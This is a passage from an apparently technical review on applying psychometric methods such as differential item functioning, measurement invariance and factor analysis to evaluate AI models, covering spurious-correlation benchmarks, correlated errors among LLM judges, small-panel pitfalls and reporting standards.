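Independent labels are most valuable when every item has the same bias, which a DIF analysis based on the model's own scores would miss. But the labels may be biased too. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that a fully accurate classifier always satisfies equalized odds, a criterion that assumes the labels were obtained without bias. If annotators label too many harmless comments in one dialect as hateful, a model that copies their judgements exactly will still satisfy equalized odds.

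Suk (2026) argues in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* that neither criterion explains a disparity, even with unlimited data. Suk favours a causal version of DIF, which treats the effect of group membership on ability, and through ability on the answer, as legitimate. Only the direct effect of group membership on the answer counts as unfair. Testing this in people requires estimating how someone would have answered as a member of another group, which depends on assumptions about what causes what. With an image classifier, a researcher can paste the same bird onto another background and see whether the answer changes. Causal claims are therefore easier to test for AI models than for exam candidates, at least when the edit changes nothing else that matters.

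### Do the benchmarks measure the same thing?

Bell and colleagues applied a psychometric idea to the benchmarks themselves. If two benchmarks both measure how well training methods prevent the use of spurious correlations, they should rank those methods similarly. But the methods' worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

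To investigate, they estimated how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log(P_reweighted / P_standard)

P is the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels in the worst cell. The standard model learns from the training data as they are, and the reweighted model gives rare cells as much weight as common ones. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made the worst cell harder to predict. Conflicting benchmarks therefore seem to measure different things, and averaging a method's results across them would be misleading.

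Bell and colleagues then checked whether benchmarks with similar values of K agreed more closely. Waterbirds did well on this test, and MultiNLI, a language benchmark in which negation words tend to accompany contradictions, did badly. Each result is based on comparisons with at most ten other benchmarks, so the smaller differences are uncertain. ImageNetBG failed more clearly, because a classifier with standard training was almost equally accurate in all of the benchmark's cells, which left no worst group for a better method to improve.

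Results also depend on the mix of images within a cell. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which bird species made up the rare cell of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably. An analyst who treats "waterbirds on land" as a uniform group can miss a failure that affects only some species.

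### Spurious correlations in vision-language models

Waterbirds tests a correlation that its designers built into the training data. That approach doesn't suit vision-language models, because they learn from enormous collections of images and text, and nobody knows in advance which correlations they have learned. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead started from a model's mistakes and looked for the correlations behind them.

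They began with the 11,225 questions about images, out of 55,911, that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading feature, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. In one example, a person holds an umbrella on a sunny day and the model answers that it is raining. For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 correlations for which at least one of three models was 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present.

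Comparing images with and without the feature is essentially a DIF test with a known correct answer, but ten images per condition is a small sample. If the feature had no effect and a model had an independent 50% chance of answering each image correctly, the model would still show a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time. At least one of three such models would do so about a third of the time. The human review makes false positives less likely, but some of the 124 cases may not be real.

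On the original 124 questions, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The comparison with guessing overstates the models' weakness, because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models are likely to pick the same wrong options. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

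Yang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to resist misleading features in general, by training two models on generated images containing some of the features and testing them on questions about the others. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for Llama-3.2-11B and from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. Another explanation is that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer, since it was wrong in all their training examples. The images without the misleading feature could test this, because models that avoid obvious answers would do badly on them too.

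Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images to captions. It used two datasets, CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can suggest the wrong type of car. The table shows rank correlations across the models.

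| | Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models may differ from smaller ones in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Across 26 comparisons, the larger model's accuracy averaged 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy averaged 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. Its worst-group accuracy was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, so the lower average doesn't show that size does harm. But increasing size didn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy, at least up to the study's limit of 3.6 billion parameters.

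Model size correlated at 0.52 with accuracy when the background and object both suggested the right type of car, but at only 0.16 when both suggested the wrong one. This may be because larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context suggests the right answer. Response bias could also explain part of the variation in worst-group accuracy, since a model that answers "urban" too readily will do badly on country cars against any background.

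Models whose developers had filtered the training data often did better. Those trained on one curated set of about 2 billion images had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on a similarly large unfiltered set. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but these averages don't control for architecture. Models trained on curated data also did better in their matched comparisons.

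### Searching for groups that nobody has named

All these benchmarks eventually require someone to name the misleading feature. *SPELUNKA* (2026) aims to find and label spurious associations in vision-language models without first specifying a classification task. An analyst who has a task, correct answers and a list of recorded characteristics can use a tree to search for the groups in which a model does badly.

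Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, developed such a method from Rasch trees, which search for DIF in the same way. FairTree splits cases wherever a model's errors change. To check for an effect of age in an essay-scoring model, for example, it sorts the essays by the writer's age and adds up the errors in that order:

W(t) = (1 / (s√n)) × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)

Rᵢ is the model's score for essay i minus the correct score, R̄ is the average error, s is the standard deviation of the errors, and n is the number of essays. The sum runs over the youngest fraction t of writers. If errors don't depend on age, W stays close to zero and goes beyond ±1.358 at some point in only about 5% of samples.

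Suppose the model scores the youngest 100 of 400 writers 0.3 points too low on average and is right on average about the rest. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The average error is −0.075, so the centred errors for the youngest 100 add up to about −22.5. Dividing by s√n, or 0.52 × 20, gives a W of about −2.2, which is significant. FairTree then splits the sample where W is furthest from zero and repeats the search within each part, correcting for the number of characteristics it tests.

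A second test applies the same procedure to squared errors. It distinguishes a model that consistently marks non-native speakers down from one that marks them erratically. In factor-model terms, consistently low marks resemble a difference in intercepts, and erratic marks resemble a difference in residual variance.

Debelak's simulations suggest that FairTree works with modest samples. With 500 cases split into two equal groups whose average errors differed by 0.4 standard deviations, it detected the difference 93.5% of the time. SliceLine, an existing tool for finding subgroups with high error, detected nothing at its default setting. A more sensitive setting detected the difference 34% of the time but also raised false alarms in 26% of datasets with no difference. FairTree was weaker for small groups. When a somewhat larger difference affected only 50 of the 500 cases, it detected the difference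 31.5% of the time.

A test can find an affected group without finding the cause. In one simulation, a model marked down essays on a particular topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always detected a problem, but it identified the topic correctly in only 66% of datasets.

FairTree also differs from DIF analysis in comparing average errors without matching on the correct score, which could mislead an auditor. For example, a model might pull every score a fifth of the way towards 2.5. Essays with a correct score of 3.5 would get 3.3, and essays with a correct score of 1.5 would get 1.7, whoever wrote them. If one group's correct scores average 3.5 and another's average 1.5, the groups' average errors will be −0.2 and +0.2. FairTree would report bias, even though equally good essays get equal scores. An auditor who finds such a difference should repeat the comparison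 among essays with the same correct score.

### Which tool suits which kind of conflation?

When the cue is a group, the choice of method depends mainly on what the analyst can measure. If the labels are reliable and the construct is a simple category, a benchmark with separate results for each cell is the most direct test, and it needs no anchor items. DIF analysis is better for graded constructs or when no correct answers exist. A tree can find groups to investigate, but the analyst should then confirm the result with matched cases or edited texts.

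Benchmarks can also detect merged concepts if one concept serves as the nuisance feature in a test of the other. A researcher could collect comments with an insult, a threat, both or neither, and check whether the presence of a threat changes how often a model reports an insult. This requires clear labels for both concepts and enough examples of each combination. A factor model with human reference data is more suitable for attributes such as vigour and dedication, which come in degrees and have no right answers.

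Merged groups are the hardest case for both invariance tests and spurious-correlation benchmarks. A model that gives every group the same spread of answers, whatever the correct answer is, satisfies equalized odds and passes an invariance test. Worst-group accuracy can expose the error when the correct answer depends on the group, as in the question about religious hiring, because giving everyone the same answer must be wrong for someone. For opinions, where individual answers aren't right or wrong, the analyst still needs survey data and an equivalence test.

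## When do these tests give the wrong answer about a model?

Psychometricians developed factor models and DIF tests for large samples of people who answer separately. Studies of AI models rarely meet those conditions, and each departure tends to bias the results in a particular direction. Even a study that met every condition could mislead, because a factor found across many models may not describe how any one of them handles concepts.

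### Models that make the same mistakes

Most of the tests treat respondents as independent. Language models share training data, developers and often a common ancestor, so their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k such models are worth is

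n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the average correlation. Nine models are therefore worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more hardly helps, because n can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Larger panels gave similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on three tasks of this kind. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so choosing models from different developers helps, but not much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions.

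The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers.

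A panel of nine models isn't always worth two respondents. These figures describe votes on a single question, and models may get the same question wrong simply because it is hard, which an item response model already allows for. (Kohli found that difficulty explained little of the overlap, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not be what makes a question hard for a model.) The effective size also depends on what the analyst wants to know. When Li and colleagues measured how much the judges' departures from the human labels varied, the same 32 judges were worth 4.2 to 6.5 independent human labels.

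Shared errors matter most when an analyst uses a panel of models in place of human raters, for example to match comments on hostility before a DIF test. The analyst can then mistake agreement within the panel for accuracy. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 pairs but were wrong on about 9.1% of them, whereas equally accurate judges who erred independently would almost never all be wrong together. If every model in the panel overrates the hostility of a dialect, matching on their ratings will hide the same bias in the model under test.

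When the respondents are models, treating related models as independent makes standard errors too small. Suppose a DIF test compares two groups of 25 models, each with five models from each of five families, and no family is in both groups. If models in the same family correlate at 0.5 on whatever the test compares, the variance of each group's average is 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 3 times what the analyst assumes. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would then give a false alarm about 26% of the time.

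Repeated runs cause the same problem, and the analyst can correct for them by averaging each model's runs or giving them less weight. Contreras weighted each model's 15 runs by 1/15, so that 25 models counted as 25 respondents. That doesn't correct for shared developers, and the 25 models came from 17 developers. Standard corrections for clusters also work badly when there are few clusters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval* that with 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Lin advises researchers with fewer than five models to treat the results as a description of those models only.

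The items must also be independent, meaning that answers to different items are unrelated once the trait is known. A model that answers a whole questionnaire in one response can break this rule by copying its earlier answers. Guastadisegni, Cagnone and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Lagrange Multiplier Test for Assessing Measurement Invariance*, simulated such violations for four versions of a DIF test. Mild dependence did little harm, but strong dependence produced too many false positives. A strongly non-normal trait distribution made real DIF harder to detect in small samples. Panels that mix a cluster of old models with a cluster of new ones could easily have such a distribution.

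### More items than models

The safety analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 5,255 items and at most 192 models, whereas a school exam might have 40 questions and thousands of pupils. The two-parameter statistical model needs a discrimination and a difficulty for every item, and with a small panel some of these have no finite best estimate. If an item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If nearly every model passes an item, its estimated difficulty can fall towards minus infinity.

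To check whether the items that best discriminate among one set of models also do so among another, the researchers split the models into two random halves and fitted the item response model to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured their discrimination in the other. On average over ten splits, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Some items can reach the top 25 because their estimates are high by chance in that half, and these estimates tend to be lower in the other half.

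The researchers then added prior distributions that make extreme parameter values less likely. The items now kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination. The full panel should give steadier estimates than either half, but a study with only 50 models would give less steady ones.

When discrimination estimates are unstable, an item may seem steep in one group and flat in the other by chance, which can look like non-uniform DIF. Priors reduce this risk, but they also pull the two groups' estimates together and can hide a real difference. The Rasch model avoids the problem by assuming that all items discriminate equally, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their data contradicted this assumption on all eight benchmarks. With a small panel, an analyst may therefore have to choose between the Rasch model, which is stable but wrong, and a more realistic model with unreliable estimates.

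Running each model more times can't make up for testing too few models. In a study of 25 models and 300 items, the models' average answers can vary along at most 24 independent dimensions, however often each model repeats the test. Any further dimensions come from variation between runs of the same model.

Small panels also make it easy to misread non-significant tests as evidence that concepts have merged or that the items are invariant.

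### When every model gives the same answer

Items that every model passes or every model fails provide no information about differences between models, so analysts usually remove them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 items that had no variation or no valid answers. Removing such items is sensible for estimation, but it can hide a conflation that all the models share. If every moderation model in a panel labels a courteous threat as an insult, that item has no variance, and the analyst will discard the clearest evidence of the mistake.

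A narrow range of respondents also lowers correlations. Suppose two traits have a φ of 0.9 across all language models, from the weakest to the best, and an analyst studies only the leading ones. If the standard deviation of the first trait in this panel is a fraction u of its value among all models, and the relationship is otherwise unchanged, the new correlation is

φ′ = uφ / √(1 − φ² + u²φ²)

With u = 1/3, φ′ is 0.57. The same two traits would look almost merged in the wide panel and clearly distinct in the narrow one. Each estimate is correct, but only for the models in its panel. Reliability coefficients also depend on the range, as in Zhu's simulations of judges.

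Near-constant answers also distort sample-size planning. Lin describes a case in which researchers put the spread of a model's answers into a standard power formula. Because the answers varied so little, the formula gave a required sample size that was a fraction of the usual one for humans. Lin recommends counting independent units, such as separate prompts or models, instead of individual answers.

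### Fit limits made for noisier respondents

The usual cutoffs for fit indices, such as a drop of 0.01 in CFI, come from simulations of data resembling human questionnaire responses. An AI model's answers are often much less noisy, which can change the test result even when the violation of invariance is the same size.

The same difference between groups can pass a test based on CFI among real people and fail it among simulated people, because the simulated answers contain less error. Suppose six items measure one trait with a variance of 1, each item has a loading of 0.6, and one item's intercept is 0.15 points higher for women than for men. The error in each item has a standard deviation of 0.8 among real people but only 0.2 among simulated people. Requiring equal intercepts lowers CFI by about 0.006 in a large sample of real people, so the questionnaire passes. The same intercept difference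 causes 16 times as much misfit among simulated people, because misfit is inversely proportional to the error variance. The baseline misfit in the formula for CFI grows only about eightfold, so CFI falls by about 0.012 and the questionnaire fails.

A noisier model would pass more easily, so a researcher could make a model appear invariant by adding random variation to its answers. The safest remedy is to report the intercept difference in scale points, since it is 0.15 in both cases. The researcher can also simulate invariant data with the model's loadings, error variances and sample size to learn how far the fit index would fall by chance.

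### Many tests and many choices

A DIF analysis of 40 fair items, each tested at the 5% level, has an 87% chance of flagging at least one if the tests are independent. Family-wise control keeps the chance of any false alarm across the set at 5%. Lin recommends the Holm procedure, which starts by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It then compares each next smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests left, and stops at the first one above its limit. Suppose five items have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. The limits for the first three are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167. The third p-value is above its limit, so only the first two items count as having DIF, compared with four without the correction.

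The Holm procedure can correct only for tests that the researcher counts. Three prompt wordings, two temperatures, three sets of anchor items and two fit limits give 36 possible analyses of the same question, and querying a model is cheap enough that a researcher can run all 36. Lin therefore wants researchers to name a few main comparisons in advance, apply Holm to those, and disclose every other variant, including abandoned prompts. For a larger but limited set of exploratory tests, Lin accepts control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items.

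Neither correction fixes p-values that were already wrong. If dependence between models has made every standard error too small, Holm will still allow too many false positives. It also doesn't filter out differences that are real but trivial.

### A factor across models need not exist inside any of them

Suppose three moderation models score four comments for insult and threat, and they differ only in how strict they are.

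| Model | Score | Neither | Insult only | Threat only | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Insult | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| A | Threat | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| B | Insult | 20 | 70 | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| B | Threat | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 | 45 |
| C | Insult | 30 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| C | Threat | 30 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 55 |

Across the three models, average insult and threat scores correlate perfectly, so a panel study would find a single trait. Within each model, the correlation across comments is exactly zero, because each score responds only to its own concept. Pooling all 12 pairs of scores gives a correlation of about 0.10, which matches neither the correlation across models nor the correlation within each model.

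The general case takes two lines. Let model j score comment i as

insult = uⱼ + aᵢ

threat = vⱼ + bᵢ

where a and b average zero over the comments. The correlation across models depends only on the model terms, u and v, and the correlation within a model depends only on the comment terms, a and b. Nothing connects the two pairs, so any correlation at one level is compatible with any correlation at the other. In the table, u and v are identical while a and b are unrelated. The fifty moderation models in the opening section were the reverse case, with separate traits across the panel and merged concepts inside every model.

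Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, illustrate the same problem in people with the example of typing. People who type faster make fewer errors, because they are better typists, but a person who has to type faster than usual makes more. Patterns across people are sure to match patterns within a person only under ergodicity, a strict condition that requires each person's behaviour to be stable over time and the same process to govern everyone. Otherwise, even the number of latent traits can differ between the two levels. *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology* concludes that analyses of differences between people rarely apply to individuals. Language models are unlikely to be an exception, since developers train them differently and keep replacing them.

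Psychometricians disagree about what this means for treating latent traits as causes. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden concluded in 2003 that a trait in a standard psychometric model can explain why people differ but has no causal role inside any one person. Weinberger objected that if a latent trait is a cause at all, it must act within individuals. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) credits this objection with making clear how strong such models' assumptions are. Both views count against reading a panel's factor as a mechanism. The factor doesn't describe any individual model on the 2003 view, while Weinberger's view implies that anyone who treats it as a cause is making a claim about individual models that the panel hasn't tested. The component that explains 47.1% of the variance in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* is a factor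 of this kind.

Panel data can still help indirectly. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely from differences between people. They propose stating a theory precisely enough to predict both differences between individuals and changes within one, then ruling out theories that get either wrong. Suppose the theory is that safety training gives models a general wariness that raises all their hostility scores. It would predict that models with more of this training give comments higher scores for both insult and threat, and that adding a threat to a comment raises its insult score. A panel can test the first prediction, but testing the second requires edited comments.

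Researchers can study individual models much more easily than individual people. They can give one model thousands of comments, each in a new session, without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the scores. But they have to vary the comments to learn what the scores respond to, because rerunning the same prompt mostly measures randomness in the output.

### Do simulated people need to pass at all?

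Some survey researchers think invariance testing is overrated even for humans. In 2021, Welzel and colleagues argued that invariance tests between countries often fail because a country's average is close to the end of a closed scale. Answers then have little room to vary, which shrinks the correlations between items even if everyone understands the questions the same way. For example, if 95% of people agree with one item and 60% with another, the correlation between the two answers can't exceed 0.28. Welzel and colleagues gave more weight to whether a measure relates to outside variables as theory predicts than to invariance.

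Meuleman and colleagues replied in 2022 that factor models for ordered answers already account for the ends of the scale, and that a sensible correlation with an outside variable doesn't make averages comparable. For example, adding five points to every score in one country leaves the correlations within that country unchanged but makes its average five points too high. The arithmetical argument is still a useful warning for language models, which often give nearly the same answer every time. An analyst who fits a linear factor model to such answers may find a failure of invariance that a model with thresholds would not.

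In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) call factor fit and invariance "trivial and irrelevant" as measures of how well a model simulates personality, because human populations often fail the same tests. In one cross-country study they cite, CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90. They argue that a simulation could hardly be closer to people than human populations are to one another. They also want a measure that can show progress while simulations are still poor. Their method keeps the human questionnaires but compares how average traits change with age in simulated and real populations.

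A failed test doesn't make a simulation worthless. If people fail too, the natural response is to measure how badly each group fails. *Plausible but Not Valid* did this by comparing how many pairs of subscales were hard to tell apart in human and simulated answers. Such measures can also show progress. If φ between two traits is 0.60 among people and falls from 0.97 to 0.80 in successive models, the newer models are closer to people, even though all of them would fail a strict test.

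Age curves can't replace this evidence, because if two traits both rise with age in people, a model that merges them could reproduce both curves. Lin doesn't respond to Bai and colleagues directly, but Lin's workflow also requires scalar or threshold invariance before anyone compares the average scores of people and personas.

Even when a simulation passes, its realistic pattern of correlations is weak evidence that the model distinguishes the concepts by their meaning. *Plausible but Not Valid* included a baseline with no language model, only a statistical model of how answers go together, fitted to other respondents. This baseline beat all 37 language models on the parts of the audit that depend mainly on the sample. The best language models matched or exceeded it only on mediation and demographic effects.

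Memorizing the questionnaires could also produce good results, but the same study found little sign of this. When the researchers tested the models' recall of the Lithuanian items, 22 of the 37 models never showed high recall, and recall was unrelated to the overall audit score (rank correlation of −0.04). The models may still have learned from the English versions.

### Invariant scores can predict unequally

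A score can pass an invariance test and still be less useful for some groups than for others. Suppose a hostility score equals a comment's true hostility plus an error with a variance of 0.25, in both dialect A and dialect B. The score is fully invariant. But if true hostility has a variance of 1 in A and 0.25 in B, the score's reliability, which is the true variance divided by the total, is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. Its correlation with true hostility is the square root of its reliability, or 0.89 in A and 0.71 in B.

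The best estimate of true hostility for a comment that scores 2 also differs by dialect, at 1.6 in dialect A and 1.0 in dialect B. If a platform removes every comment that scores above 2, the comments it removes in dialect B will be milder on average than those it removes in dialect A, even though the score doesn't depend on dialect when comments are equally hostile. If the platform corrected for this by using a different cut-off for each dialect, it would treat equally hostile comments differently.

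For the same reason, equal prediction across groups doesn't establish that a test's questions are free of differential item functioning (DIF). Cleary's comparisons of SAT scores with college grades could show whether the scores predicted grades equally well across groups, but not whether individual questions had DIF.

### What should a study report?

Lin and Zhu both recommend detailed reporting standards. For a study of conflation, the most useful items are:

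- what counts as a respondent, and whether the correlations describe differences between models or between texts, personas or runs within one model
- the number of models, families and developers, and how the analysis handled the dependence between them
- the exact model versions, dates, settings and prompts, including prompts the researchers abandoned
- how many items they removed for lack of variation, and what those items asked
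- φ with a confidence interval for each model or group, next to the human value for the same material
- the size of any DIF in scale points or percentage points, the anchor items, and the result with a different set of anchors
- the fit limits, equivalence margins and main comparisons chosen in advance, and the total number of tests
- for a judge, its error rates against known answers, and any reliability coefficient next to the value that error-free scores would give
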